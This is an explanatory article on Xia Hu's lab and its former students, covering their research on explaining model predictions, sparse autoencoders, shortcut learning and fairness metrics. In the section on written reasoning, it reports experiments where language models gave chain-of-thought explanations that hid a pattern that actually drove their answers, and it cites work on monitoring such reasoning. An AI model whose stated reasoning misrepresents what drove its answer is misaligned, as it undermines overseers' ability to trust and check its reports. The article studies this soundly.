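# Xia Hu's students and their work on explainable and trustworthy AI

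## Xia Hu's lab and the researchers it trained

Xia "Ben" Hu is a computer scientist who ran the DATA Lab, first at Texas A&M University and later at Rice University. He now works at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Several of his former doctoral students have gone on to study when it is reasonable to rely on a machine learning model. Their papers cover methods for explaining a model's predictions, ways to make models treat demographic groups more evenly, and, more recently, the behavior of large language models.

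A large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Trustworthiness covers the properties that justify relying on a model, such as explainability, fairness, robustness and reliability. Explainability, used here interchangeably with interpretability, is the ability to present a model's behavior in terms people understand. A model can have some of these properties and lack others. For example, it can give the same answer every time for a bad reason. An explanation can also be easy to read but wrong about what the model relied on.

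Hu came to this work from data mining, the search for patterns in large collections of records. In his doctoral work at Arizona State University under Huan Liu, *Mining Content and Relations for Social Spammer Detection* (Hu, 2015), he set out to find the fake accounts that flood services such as Twitter with unwanted messages. Filters designed for email work less well there because the messages are short and full of improvised abbreviations, many users follow back anyone who follows them, and spammers keep changing tactics. Hu combined the text of the messages with the network of who follows whom, then added the sentiment of the messages and knowledge from other media. The work aims throughout to improve detection, and no chapter examines why a detector flags one account and not another.

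Before joining Rice, according to his faculty page there, Hu did postdoctoral work at Arizona State and the Phoenix Veterans Affairs health system and was an associate professor at Texas A&M. Hefei University of Technology's *胡侠* (2026), an announcement of a talk he gave that January, lists his current position as assistant to the director and leading scientist at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and credits him with more than 200 papers and over 40,000 citations. The talk was about running LLMs on less memory, and its abstract does not mention explanation.

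### How explanation entered the lab

Part of the push came from funding. In May 2017, DARPA, the US military's research funding agency, launched a program on explainable AI. It backed eleven teams, including one at Texas A&M, to build systems that could explain their decisions to users. Hu lists the program among his funders, along with the National Science Foundation (NSF), the National Institutes of Health and companies including Adobe, Apple and Google.

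An older CV of Ninghao Liu, one of the students on the DARPA project, lists the project's title as "Transforming Deep Learning to Harness the Interpretability of Shallow Models". People can read a shallow model such as a small decision tree, but a deep network has too many interacting parts to read directly. The Texas A&M team worked on mimic learning, in which researchers train a simple model to reproduce the outputs of a complicated one and then study the simple one. The simple model may match those outputs without reflecting the complicated model's reasons for them. Liu also belonged to an NSF project that used interpretation to study adversarial learning, which deals with attempts to fool models and ways to resist them.

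Ninghao Liu's own interest predates the DARPA program. On his current page, he traces it to a 2016 group presentation of a paper on whether we should trust machine learning models. He does not name the paper, but the description fits "Why Should I Trust You?", in which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced the explanation method LIME that year. Liu was then working on anomaly detection, the task of picking out records that do not fit the rest, and he came to think that an anomaly detector needs explanations. He also began to wonder whether explainability and security were two sides of the same coin. The two are connected because knowing what a model relies on also helps an attacker who wants to fool it.

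So Hu's work on spam detection was closely related to explanation. A spammer is a kind of anomaly, and Liu and Hu co-wrote an encyclopedia entry on spam detection in 2017.

It is harder to settle how much the grant mattered relative to the presentation. The presentation came first, so the grant cannot have started Liu's interest. But Liu lists five conference papers for 2018 with "interpretation" or "explanation" in the title, all of them with Hu, and none for 2017, when the closest thing is a journal article on an interpretable classifier for health forums. Funding for students' time probably accounts for some of that increase. The lab can take credit for its work on the problem but not for posing it, since outsiders had written the paper that caught Liu's attention and a government agency had decided that explanation was worth funding.

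### Where the students went

Mengnan Du earned his doctorate at Texas A&M under Hu and then became an assistant professor at the New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT), where he held a faculty seed grant by April 2023. He now says he is an assistant professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. He works on trustworthy machine learning, especially explaining LLMs, and has also worked on applications in law, finance and bioinformatics. NJIT lists a project under his name on shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but fails elsewhere. The project runs from October 2023 to September 2027.

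Ninghao Liu started with Hu at Texas A&M in January 2016, defended his dissertation in November 2020 and received his doctorate in 2021. That August he joined the University of Georgia as an assistant professor. He moved to Hong Kong in October 2025, and Hong Kong Polytechnic University's *Prof. LIU Ninghao* lists him as an assistant professor in its Department of Computing. Liu says that after years of reading and writing papers on explainable AI (XAI), he kept asking himself "is XAI really helping us?" LLMs added to his doubts, because many of the older techniques and some of their assumptions no longer seemed to matter much. His group now tries to make explanations useful for tasks such as improving or defending a model.

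Daochen Zha, another of Hu's doctoral students, went into industry. His early work with the lab had little to do with explanation. His GitHub profile features RLCard, a toolkit for training programs to play card games, and DouZero, which learned the Chinese card game DouDizhu by playing against itself. He later turned to data-centric AI, which tries to improve a system by improving its data instead of its model. He was at Airbnb as of mid-2026. *JourneyFormer* (Zha, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the company now uses to rank search results. The system feeds a guest's past bookings, cancellations, reviews and page views into a Transformer, the type of network that underlies LLMs. The paper measures success by bookings and is not about trustworthiness.

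Zirui Liu is at the University of Minnesota. His own page says he worked with both Hu and Vladimir Braverman at Rice, so the two share any credit for his training. In an October 2024 interview for the university's *Meet the Faculty*, he recalls studying control science, the theory of steering devices such as motors, and teaching himself to program graphics processors in his spare time. Most of his work makes models run more efficiently. It connects to trustworthiness through his method of looking for oddities in how models behave and designing controlled experiments to test a hypothesis about the cause. He compares this approach to Mendel's experiments with peas.

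Guanchu Wang had the same two supervisors and finished at Rice in 2025. He is an assistant professor at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte. In his profile there, *Dr. Guanchu (Gary) Wang*, he describes his focus as the explainability, reliability and safety of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include LLMs. The papers he lists cover nearly every line of work in the lab, including computing explanations faster, fairness when the data shift, and training models with less memory.

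Ruixiang Tang probably also trained in Hu's lab. He was publishing with Hu, Du and Ninghao Liu by 2020. His Rutgers University profile, *Ryan Tang*, lists a Rice doctorate and a research program in trustworthy AI, but not his supervisor.

These people are a sample, chosen because their later work bears on trust in AI, and the choice makes the lab's work look narrower than it was. The Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of doctoral advisers and their students, lists five students in its entry *Xia Ben Hu*: Xiao Huang, Nur Hafieza Ismail, Haifeng Jin, Ninghao Liu and Qingquan Song. Only Liu is on both lists, so both must be far from complete. Jin is best known for AutoKeras, software that searches for a good neural network design so that the user does not have to choose one by hand. Hu calls it the most used automated deep learning system on GitHub. He describes the group's aim as machine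 learning that is both "automated and interpretable", and a history that followed Jin and Song would be about the automation.

### Tracing influence

Sharing a supervisor proves little about where an idea came from. There is better evidence if the alumni keep writing papers with Hu and with each other, if they reuse definitions and methods from the lab's papers in their later ones, or if people with no tie to the lab use the results.

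Co-authorship is the easiest connection to check. *Language Ranker*, published in 2025 at AAAI, a large general AI conference, proposes a metric for comparing how well LLMs perform in languages with a lot of available text and in languages with little. Its authors include Zirui Liu, Ninghao Liu and Mengnan Du, according to the author page *Ninghao Liu 0001* in dblp, a computer science bibliography. All three had left Hu's lab by the time the paper appeared, for Minnesota, Georgia and New Jersey, and Hu is not an author. Their working relationships continued after they left the lab, but the author list can't show whether the paper's idea owes anything to their time there.

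Another of the paper's authors, Yucheng Shi, was Ninghao Liu's doctoral student. Shi defended his dissertation in January 2026 and was due to join Tencent AI Lab in Seattle. Xuansheng Wu, also a student of Liu's, had defended a month earlier. Both published with Du as well as Liu, so the lab's alumni now train people together to some extent. Wu, for example, co-wrote a 2025 survey with Du and Liu on sparse autoencoders, small networks that help researchers read a model's internal activity.

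Recent papers that still carry Hu's name may reflect older work, because journal publication can come long after a preprint. dblp's page for Daochen Zha lists a survey of data-centric AI, written with Hu, under 2025, when Zha was already publishing with Airbnb colleagues. The survey had been available as a preprint since March 2023. A paper on explaining graph neural networks, by Wang, Hu, both Lius and others, also appeared as a preprint in 2023 and has a 2025 journal date. Counting these papers as new collaborations would overstate how closely the group still works together. *MQuAKE-Remastered*, a 2025 conference paper by Hu, Zha, Ninghao Liu, Shi and others about testing methods that edit facts stored in an LLM, is stronger evidence of continued collaboration.

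The network also includes people from the Arizona State lab where Hu trained. Huan Liu, his adviser there, co-wrote a 2021 article with Hu, Du and Ninghao Liu on adversarial attacks from the perspective of interpretation. Huiji Gao, whom Hu thanked in 2015 as a fellow member of the lab, works at Airbnb and co-wrote *JourneyFormer*. Some of the apparent influence of Hu's lab may come from Huan Liu's lab.

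Borrowed definitions and methods would be better evidence of shared ideas, but they are harder to establish because the thing borrowed has to be distinctive. It would be good evidence of Texas A&M's influence if Du took a particular training procedure from a paper he wrote there and applied it to LLMs, but not if he defined explainability the way everyone else does. Zha and colleagues largely discuss which events in a guest's history to keep and how to make the most of scarce bookings by crediting each one to the searches of the previous seven days. Any engineer would have to make such decisions when a few guests have hundreds of thousands of recorded events and bookings are rare, so their resemblance to data-centric AI isn't enough to show that the ideas were borrowed from it.

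Use by outsiders shows that the work mattered to people with no stake in the lab, but most of the evidence of such use so far comes from the researchers being credited. Zirui Liu reports that KIVI, a method for shrinking an LLM's working memory, largely inspired a feature in Hugging Face's software library, and that llama.cpp uses another of his methods, Self-Extend. He told the University of Minnesota that seeing his work in such packages was his biggest achievement so far. Claims like these can be checked in the projects' code and documentation, which makes them better evidence than the thousands of GitHub stars on AutoKeras or DouZero, since anyone can star a program without running it.

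## Explaining predictions and explaining language models

*Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Du, Liu and Hu, 2018) separates models that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules, from models that need a post-hoc explanation, which is produced after training. It also separates explanations of a whole model from explanations of a single prediction.

One of their examples is a rule-based model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. One of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk. This counterintuitive rule held in the data because hospitals treated asthma patients more aggressively. A doctor could find the rule by reading the model, but a deep network can't be read that way, so a researcher needs a post-hoc method. To learn about the whole network, she might shuffle the values of one feature across the test data and measure how much accuracy falls. To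 explain a single prediction, she would score how much each part of the input contributed, which is called attribution.

In their account, a readable model gives an exact explanation but may predict less well, while a post-hoc method preserves the model's accuracy but only approximates how it works. They count mimic learning, the approach behind the lab's DARPA project, as a way to build a readable model. But the resulting model only approximates the original network, which is the weakness they attribute to post-hoc methods, so the two categories overlap a little.

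The lab deserves little credit for the categories. The 2018 survey cites earlier work for the built-in and post-hoc split, and Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) at Berkeley made nearly the same distinction a few months later in *Interpretable machine learning*.

### Attribution and faithfulness

Suppose a classifier rates a film review 0.80 positive, and deleting the word "moving" lowers the rating to 0.35. The attribution score for "moving" is then 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45.

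Suppose another method picks out "masterpiece" in the same review. Most readers would accept that explanation, since the word ought to make a review positive. But if deleting it only lowers the rating to 0.79, the classifier hardly used it. The explanation is plausible, because it makes sense to people, but it isn't faithful, because it doesn't show what the model relied on. Conversely, if deleting the director's name lowers the rating to 0.40, an explanation that highlights the name is faithful even though it looks odd, and the classifier probably has a problem.

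Du and colleagues wrote in 2018 that when an explanation looks wrong, it is extremely hard to tell whether the model or the explanation method is at fault.

Deletion also has problems. A sentence with a missing word may be unlike anything in the training data, so part of the drop could come from the broken grammar. Replacing the missing part can also mislead. If we cover part of a photo with a green patch, for example, the network may treat the patch as evidence of grass. And if a review contains both "moving" and "touching", deleting either word may change little because the other is still there, so both get low scores.

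### The 2019 decomposition method

In *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, Du, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2019) instead took the scores from the network's own calculations. Their method, REAT, applies to recurrent networks, which were then a standard choice for classifying text.

A recurrent network reads one word at a time and updates a list of numbers called the hidden state. The state after word t is hₜ, and the state after the last word is hₙ. For each class, such as "positive", the network has a list of weights w. It multiplies these by the final state to get a raw score, w · hₙ, and converts the raw scores into probabilities. The problem is to divide the raw score w · hₙ among the words.

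An obvious solution is to credit each word with the change it made to the state, w · (hₜ − hₜ₋₁). But the network also forgets, since it keeps only part of the old state at each step. REAT therefore starts from this rule:

hₜ = αₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Here αₜ gives the fraction of each number that the network keeps, ⊙ means multiplying the lists entry by entry, and eₜ is what the new word adds. We can read hₜ and αₜ off the network as it runs and subtract to find eₜ. What a word adds then shrinks every time the network reads another word, so the word's score is:

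Sₜ = w · (eₜ ⊙ αₜ₊₁ ⊙ … ⊙ αₙ)

For example, suppose the state is a single number, w is 1, and the text has two words. The state is 1.0 after the first word. At the second word, the network keeps half of that, or 0.5, and the state ends at 0.9, so the second word added 0.4. REAT therefore gives 0.5 to the first word and 0.4 to the second. The obvious solution gives them 1.0 and −0.1, which makes the second word look like evidence against the class. Both pairs of scores add up to 0.9, so a correct total doesn't show that the scores are faithful.

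The score for a phrase is the sum of the scores for its words. These sums can account for negation because each word's score depends on the network's state when it read the word. The score for "serve" can therefore reflect a "doesn't" that came before it. In one example, a reviewer complained that a film doesn't serve up many laughs, and the network was 99.46% confident that the review was negative. The word "does" counted against that prediction, while the phrase "doesn't serve up" counted strongly for it.

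The team again used deletion to test faithfulness. They took 142 film-review texts with two parts joined by "but", used each method to pick the more influential part, deleted that part, and measured the average fall in the predicted probability. A bigger fall means the method found a part the network relied on more. They tested three recurrent networks: a GRU, for which the forgetting rule is exact; an LSTM, for which it is an approximation; and a GRU that processes text in both directions.

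| Network | REAT | Best existing method | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.311 | 0.301 | 0.209 |
| LSTM | 0.318 | 0.253 | 0.188 |
| Two-way GRU | 0.196 | 0.178 | 0.092 |

REAT ranked first every time, but its 0.01 lead on the GRU means little with 142 texts. Its lead over LIME is more convincing. The team did not run this test on single words, because deleting an irrelevant word can also cause a big drop by breaking the grammar. Instead, they checked whether positive words scored higher than negative ones, which measures plausibility.

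REAT also helped find the network's mistakes. The LSTM rated a review that called an actor "talented and terribly charismatic" as negative with 99.97% confidence, and REAT attributed this mostly to "terribly". The team then looked at the word's scores in general and found that the error was in the network, not the explanation, because the network consistently treated "terribly" as negative, much like "terrible".

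### The survey of explainability for language models

*Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) covers the Transformer models that had replaced recurrent networks. Hu is not one of its nine authors, but Du, Ninghao Liu and Fan Yang, who had all worked on REAT, are.

They define explainability as the lab's 2018 survey did, and credit the definition to that survey and to a 2017 paper by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, which was the survey's own source for it. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery*, also from 2023, cites the 2018 survey as one of five sources for the claim that the field has no agreed definition.

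The 2023 survey also keeps the division between explaining one prediction and explaining the whole model, and it cites REAT as an example of decomposition. Its main addition is a split based on how people adapt a language model to a task.

In the older approach, developers take a model trained on unlabeled text and fine-tune it by training it further on labeled examples of the task. Models used this way, such as BERT, usually have up to about a billion parameters. In the newer approach, users describe the task in a prompt. The survey divides prompted models into base models, such as GPT-3, and assistants, such as GPT-4, which are trained further to follow instructions.

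For single predictions by fine-tuned models, the survey starts with attribution. Besides deletion and decomposition, it covers gradients, which measure how much small changes in the input affect the output, and simple stand-in models such as LIME's. Other methods look at attention weights, which control how much the model draws on each word when processing another. Researchers disagree about whether these weights explain predictions, because the words with the highest weights are often not the ones that matter most to the prediction. Still other methods explain a prediction through examples, by finding either a small edit to the input that would change it or the training examples that influenced it most.

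Researchers often use probes to study a whole model. A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input and predicts some property of the text, such as whether a verb is in the past tense. If it succeeds, the activity contains that information, but the model may not use it. Researchers can also study individual neurons. In one OpenAI project, GPT-4 wrote a description of what activates a neuron in GPT-2 and used the description to predict the neuron's activity on new text. The researchers scored the description by how closely the predictions matched the neuron's actual activity.

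Zhao and colleagues argue that many of these methods work poorly for prompted models. Some take too much computation to run on models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and a simple stand-in model can't capture a long chain of reasoning. Researchers therefore study how base models learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. In one study, researchers flipped the labels on those examples, so that positive reviews were marked negative. Large models learned to flip their answers, while small ones mostly kept to what they had learned in training. For assistants, the survey covers why they make things up, how to measure their confidence, and what the extra training changed.

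The split helps readers find papers, but the methods overlap. The survey notes that people also use many of the whole-model methods on prompted models, and assistants are both fine-tuned and prompted. Some work on assistants looks for the causes of a general behavior rather than explaining one answer.

The survey's advice on evaluation is more useful because it separates plausibility from faithfulness. Researchers measure plausibility by comparing the words an explanation picks out with those that human annotators marked. For faithfulness, they change the input and measure how the model's prediction changes. "Comprehensiveness" is the drop in probability after removing the chosen words, which is 0.45 for "moving" in the film review. "Sufficiency" is the drop after keeping only those words. If the classifier rates "moving" on its own at 0.70, sufficiency is 0.10. A low number is good because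 it means the word is almost enough to support the prediction by itself.

These measures can disagree, so a paper that reports only one faithfulness score gives limited evidence that an explanation is faithful. Zhao and colleagues report that the same explanation can rank best on one measure, the share of words that must be removed before the prediction flips, and worst on sufficiency.

### Written reasoning as an explanation

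Prompted models can also explain their answers by first writing out their reasoning, called a chain of thought. This is easy to read but may not be faithful to how the model reached its answer. Zhao and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers arranged the multiple-choice examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always "(A)". GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 gave explanations that never mentioned the pattern, even when it had influenced their answers. In another experiment, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often led people to guess wrongly how the model would answer related questions.

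Written reasoning can still help someone catch dangerous behavior even when it doesn't fully explain that behavior. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes checking whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether it includes every step needed to reach the answer. It treats faithfulness as a separate question.

### Sparse autoencoders

A model may also reason without writing its steps down, so it would help to read its internal activity directly. Shu, Wu and colleagues, again including Du and Ninghao Liu, reviewed a popular method for attempting this in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

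An LLM turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations. Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to unrelated inputs such as academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual theory is that the model has more concepts than neurons, so it represents each concept with a combination of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to recover these combinations.

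Its encoder turns the list of activations, z, into a much longer list, h:

h = ReLU(zW + b)

Here W and b are numbers learned in training, and ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. Each entry in h is called a feature. The decoder then uses the features to rebuild the original activations as closely as it can:

ẑ = hV + c

V and c are also learned. Training tries to make the following loss as small as possible:

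loss = ‖z − ẑ‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is λ times the sum of the feature values, where λ sets how heavily to penalize activity. Suppose λ is 0.1, two features are active with values 3 and 1, and the squared reconstruction error is 0.5. The loss is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. If switching off the weaker feature raises the error to 0.55, the loss falls to 0.55 + 0.3 = 0.85, so training pushes toward switching it off. Training repeats this over billions of pieces of text, which leaves only a few features active at a time.

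Researchers then name each feature, often by collecting the passages that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. They can also add a feature to the model's activations to steer its output.

This loss doesn't reward a feature for matching a human concept or for affecting the model's answer, though people hope that sparsity will lead to both. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that the features may miss concepts and that the theory behind them is unproven. They also note that when researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructed ones, performance fell to about that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. They warn that researchers in this area tend to overlook well-known baselines, the simpler methods that any new method should beat.

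The survey overstates at least one result. It cites a 2024 paper by Eoin Farrell and colleagues as evidence that sparse autoencoders can remove a model's knowledge of biology with fewer side effects than existing techniques. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) lists the same paper as a negative result, in which the autoencoders did worse than the baselines.

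Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, who are outside Hu's group, name the survey as one of three they build on in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a review of 138 studies. They add a stricter standard of evidence, because a feature may have an accurate label, or be useful for steering, without being part of how the model normally works. In one case they describe, researchers edited a model's activations and changed its answer as predicted, but the edit worked through a route the model had not been using.

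### Testing them against simpler methods

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders help with the practical task of detecting a known property of a text from an LLM's activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page. For each task, they used five standard methods to train ordinary probes on the raw activations, and trained other probes on the 16 or 128 autoencoder features that differed most between the two answers. Most of the results come from Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

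They chose the best method for each task on one set of data, measured it on another, and tested whether adding the autoencoder probes to the options improved the result. With plenty of data, they chose an autoencoder probe this way on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The autoencoders did not help when training examples were scarce, when one answer was much rarer than the other, or when some of the labels were wrong.

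In one failure, a feature for the phrase "living room" responded to the English words more than to the idea. It scored 0.99 on English text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 0.64 after the text was translated into French.

The choice of baseline also matters. When both kinds of probe read only the last piece of text, the autoencoder probes won 2.2% of the time. They won 19.6% of the time when they alone could read the whole text, but 8.7% when the ordinary probes could read it too. Kantamneni and colleagues caution that probing is only a proxy for usefulness, and that even a perfect list of the model's concepts might not help much on these tasks.

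*Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports that its new autoencoder variants beat older ones on one standard benchmark, but only marginally on the 113 tasks.

Simple methods have also done well at steering. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a 2026 benchmark of methods for making a Llama model answer in a chosen language. One method takes the average activations for text in that language, subtracts the average for other text, and adds the difference to the model's activations. It scored 84.5 when applied directly and 42.3 when applied through a sparse autoencoder. But the two versions acted on different layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap.

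Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) raised a more basic doubt in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained autoencoders with some parts fixed at, or held close to, random starting values, and compared them with fully trained ones. The restricted versions scored 0.87 on a test of whether features are interpretable, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the model's knowledge. In one version, training could still turn each feature by up to about 37 degrees from its random starting direction, which leaves a fair amount of room to learn. Even so, good scores on these tests can't show that an autoencoder has found the model's real concepts.

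They also tried artificial data built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, the autoencoders accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common. The fourth recovered 43%. Missing rare features is a problem for safety work, where the concept of interest may be rare.

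Defenders reply that most of these comparisons test the wrong thing. *Position* (2025) accepts that sparse autoencoders may be worse for acting on concepts that researchers already know, but argues that they are good for discovering unknown ones. You can only train a probe if you have already thought of the property and labeled some examples. An autoencoder gives you a list of candidate concepts, which might include an unexpected one that biases a hiring model. Lamsiyah and colleagues largely agree. They recommend starting with an ordinary probe for a known property and see a stronger case for autoencoders when the aim is discovery.

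Kantamneni and colleagues' own work gives the defenders some support. While looking through features, they noticed that many sentences labeled grammatical in a well-known dataset were not. They also found that in another dataset AI-written text tended to end with a period and human text with a space, so a classifier could tell them apart without learning anything about style. Ordinary probes could reveal both problems, but the team checked this only after finding them with the autoencoder. A fair test would give one group of researchers an autoencoder and another group simpler tools, and compare what they find in the same amount of time.

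## Using explanations to find shortcuts and reduce unfairness

A classifier that recognizes AI-written text by its final period has learned a shortcut, a pattern that works in the training data but fails elsewhere. The standard example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. "The shop is not open on Sundays" follows from "The shop is closed on Sundays", but a model may label the pair a contradiction because of the word "not".

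This shortcut comes largely from the workers who wrote the training examples. To write a sentence that contradicted another, many of them simply added a negation. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that when a model saw only the second sentence of each pair, and so could not compare the two, its top cues for a contradiction were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

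A shortcut usually gives the right answer on data from the same source as the training data, so a test set from that source wouldn't reveal it. More examples from that source would only reinforce the shortcut, whereas an ordinary error, such as misreading a sentence because the model has rarely seen one of the words, will probably become less common with more examples of the word. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) reports that BERT's accuracy fell by more than 20% on test data that differed from its training data.

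Shortcuts and social bias overlap. If a lender's model rejects mortgage applications because of the applicant's surname or ZIP code, it has learned a shortcut that also discriminates. But some shortcuts, such as the "not" shortcut, don't disadvantage any particular group. A model can also treat groups unequally without using a shortcut, if the pattern it relies on holds everywhere.

### Scoring examples for shortcuts

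*Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* (Du, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2021) uses attribution to find shortcuts and to train models to rely less on them. Hu is an author, but Du did most of the work as an intern at Adobe Research, so part of the credit belongs to Adobe.

They first looked for words that often appear with a particular label. For a word w and a label y, they calculated:

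LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log(p(y|w) / p(y))

Here p(w, y) measures how often the word appears with the label, p(y|w) is the share of the word's appearances that have the label, and p(y) is the label's overall share. Suppose a third of examples are contradictions. If "not" has a p(w, y) of 0.01 and 60% of its appearances are in contradictions, it scores 0.01 × log(1.8), or about 0.006. A rarer word with a p(w, y) of 0.0001 scores only about 0.0001, even if 90% of its appearances are in contradictions. Common words therefore tend to score higher, and the top of each label's list consists mostly of negations, numbers, punctuation and words like "the".

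The team then used a gradient method to find the words that mattered most to each prediction. In 25.3% of the training examples for one task, the word with the highest attribution was in the top 5% of the list. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a small part of any vocabulary makes up most of ordinary text, so a method that picked words at random would often pick words from that 5% too. For 95% of contradictions, the word with the highest attribution was in the second sentence. This is stronger evidence, since a model that compared the sentences should draw on both.

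Each training example gets a shortcut score with two parts. The first is 1 if either of the two words with the highest attributions is in the top 5% of the list, and 0 otherwise. The second measures how similar the attributions are after the first pass through the training data and at the end of training, because models tend to learn shortcuts early. This part is 0 if the model's prediction changed between those two points. The team added the two parts and rescaled the sum to get a score, b, between 0 and 1.

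They calculated the attributions only for the last part of the network, after the encoder had mixed information between words, so a high score for "not" may partly reflect the words around it.

Finally, they trained a second copy of the model to be less confident on examples with high scores. To set its training targets, they raised each of the first model's probabilities to the power 1 − b, where b is the example's score, and rescaled the results to add up to 1. For example, suppose the first model gives contradiction, neutral and entailment probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. If b is 0, these stay the same. If b is 0.5, they become about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07, and if b is 1, each becomes one third. Training gives these targets a weight of 0.8 and the correct labels a weight of 0.2. This rewards the shortcut less, which encourages the second model to use the rest of the text.

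The table shows the percentage of correct answers BERT gave on MNLI, which has about 393,000 training pairs, and on two harder tests. One of these, HANS, has 30,000 artificial pairs designed to detect models that rely on overlapping words, and guessing would score 50% on it.

| Training method | MNLI | MNLI hard set | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | 75.4 | 52.2 |
| Shortcut scores | 84.4 | 77.1 | 58.0 |
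| Shortcut scores, shuffled between examples | 84.2 | 73.7 | 55.3 |
| Product of experts | 82.2 | 77.1 | 58.6 |

The method improved accuracy on both harder tests without lowering it on ordinary data. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, it raised accuracy from 54.0% to 57.9% on a test that breaks the link between common words and labels. But more than half of the gain on HANS remained when the team assigned the scores to the wrong examples, so much of that gain came from making the model less confident in general. The hard set is better evidence for the attributions, because the model trained with shuffled scores did worse there than one trained the ordinary way.

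Product of experts does about as well as Du and colleagues' method on the harder tests, without using explanations. Researchers first train a model that can use only the shortcut, for example by showing it only the second sentence. They then train the main model together with it, so the main model gains little from learning the same shortcut. This lowers scores on ordinary data by two points, and someone has to guess what the shortcut looks like. Du and colleagues' method needs a less specific guess, but it still assumes that the shortcut involves words that are common with one label.

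The team also planted a shortcut by adding an unusual quotation mark to 10% of the training examples labeled entailment. When they added the mark to every test example, a model with ordinary training answered "entailment" every time. With their method, the model got 30% of the contradictions and 18% of the neutral examples right, so it still relied on the shortcut for most answers.

### Shortcuts in newer models

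Better pretraining soon improved results more than these methods did. Du and colleagues report in their 2022 review that RoBERTa, a later model of similar size, did better on HANS after ordinary fine-tuning than BERT did after training designed to remove shortcuts. GPT-3 was more accurate than both on most of the harder tests they discuss, though it still did much better when the shortcut gave the right answer.

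The review mainly covers models with fewer than a billion parameters, so both it and the 2021 method are now dated. NJIT lists Du's current grant on the subject as "Towards Effective Detection and Mitigation for Shortcut Learning: A Data Modeling Framework", which suggests that he is still looking for the cause of shortcuts in the training data, as he did in 2021. That is harder with current LLMs because most developers don't release their training data.

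Researchers can still test a finished model by changing one fact and checking whether its answer changes. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this test on questions like one that spread online in February 2026, which asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Most models answered "walk", apparently because the distance was short, although the car has to be at the car wash.

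A model that answers "drive" may also be ignoring the hidden requirement, since it might always choose driving. Li and colleagues therefore paired each question with one where the requirement does not apply, such as going to the car wash to buy a gift card. Their score is how often a model chose the more demanding action when it was necessary, minus how often it did so when it was unnecessary. A model that ignores the requirement scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

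Across 100 pairs, GPT-5.4 chose the demanding action 92% of the time when it was necessary and 31% when it wasn't, for a score of 0.61. Claude Opus 4.6 always chose it when it was necessary, but also 18% of the time when it wasn't, for a score of 0.82. People scored 0.87, though this is somewhat inflated because their answers also determined which questions to include. Only one of the ten models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored higher than people. The team tested the models as they were in July 2026.

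In a separate test of seven models with downloadable weights, the team varied the distance to the car wash from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. Six recommended walking at short distances and switched to driving at some point between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. The need to bring the car made driving more likely at every distance, but it didn't override the effect of distance. This resembles a shortcut, but the experiment can't show that the models learned it from a pattern in their training data.

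Models also still have trouble with the word "not", though they may now ignore it. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites a 2026 audit by Elkins and Chun in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the prompt contained a simple negation.

Some researchers still use attributions to train models not to rely on shortcuts. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) reports better results than earlier methods but warns that a model may rely more on one shortcut when training suppresses another. It leaves LLMs to future work.

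### Measuring demographic parity

When a shortcut involves race or gender, researchers need a way to measure the unfairness before they can reduce it. One fairness condition, demographic parity, is met when a model's predictions have the same distribution in every demographic group. Departures from it are usually measured by ΔDP, the difference between two groups' average scores. Another version of ΔDP compares the share of each group that scores above a cutoff.

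Han, Jiang and colleagues, including Zirui Liu and Hu, argue in *Retiring ΔDP* (2023) that both measures can be zero even when the groups' scores are very different. Suppose a model scores loan applicants from 0 to 1. Everyone in group A gets 0.5, while half of group B gets 0.1 and half gets 0.9. Both averages are 0.5, so the difference is zero. But if the lender accepts scores of 0.8 or more, it accepts nobody in A and half of B. If it lowers the cutoff to 0.3, it accepts all of A and half of B.

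The acceptance rates show the problem only at the cutoff someone checked. Han and colleagues point out that cutoffs change in practice, for example when a college has more applicants one year than the next.

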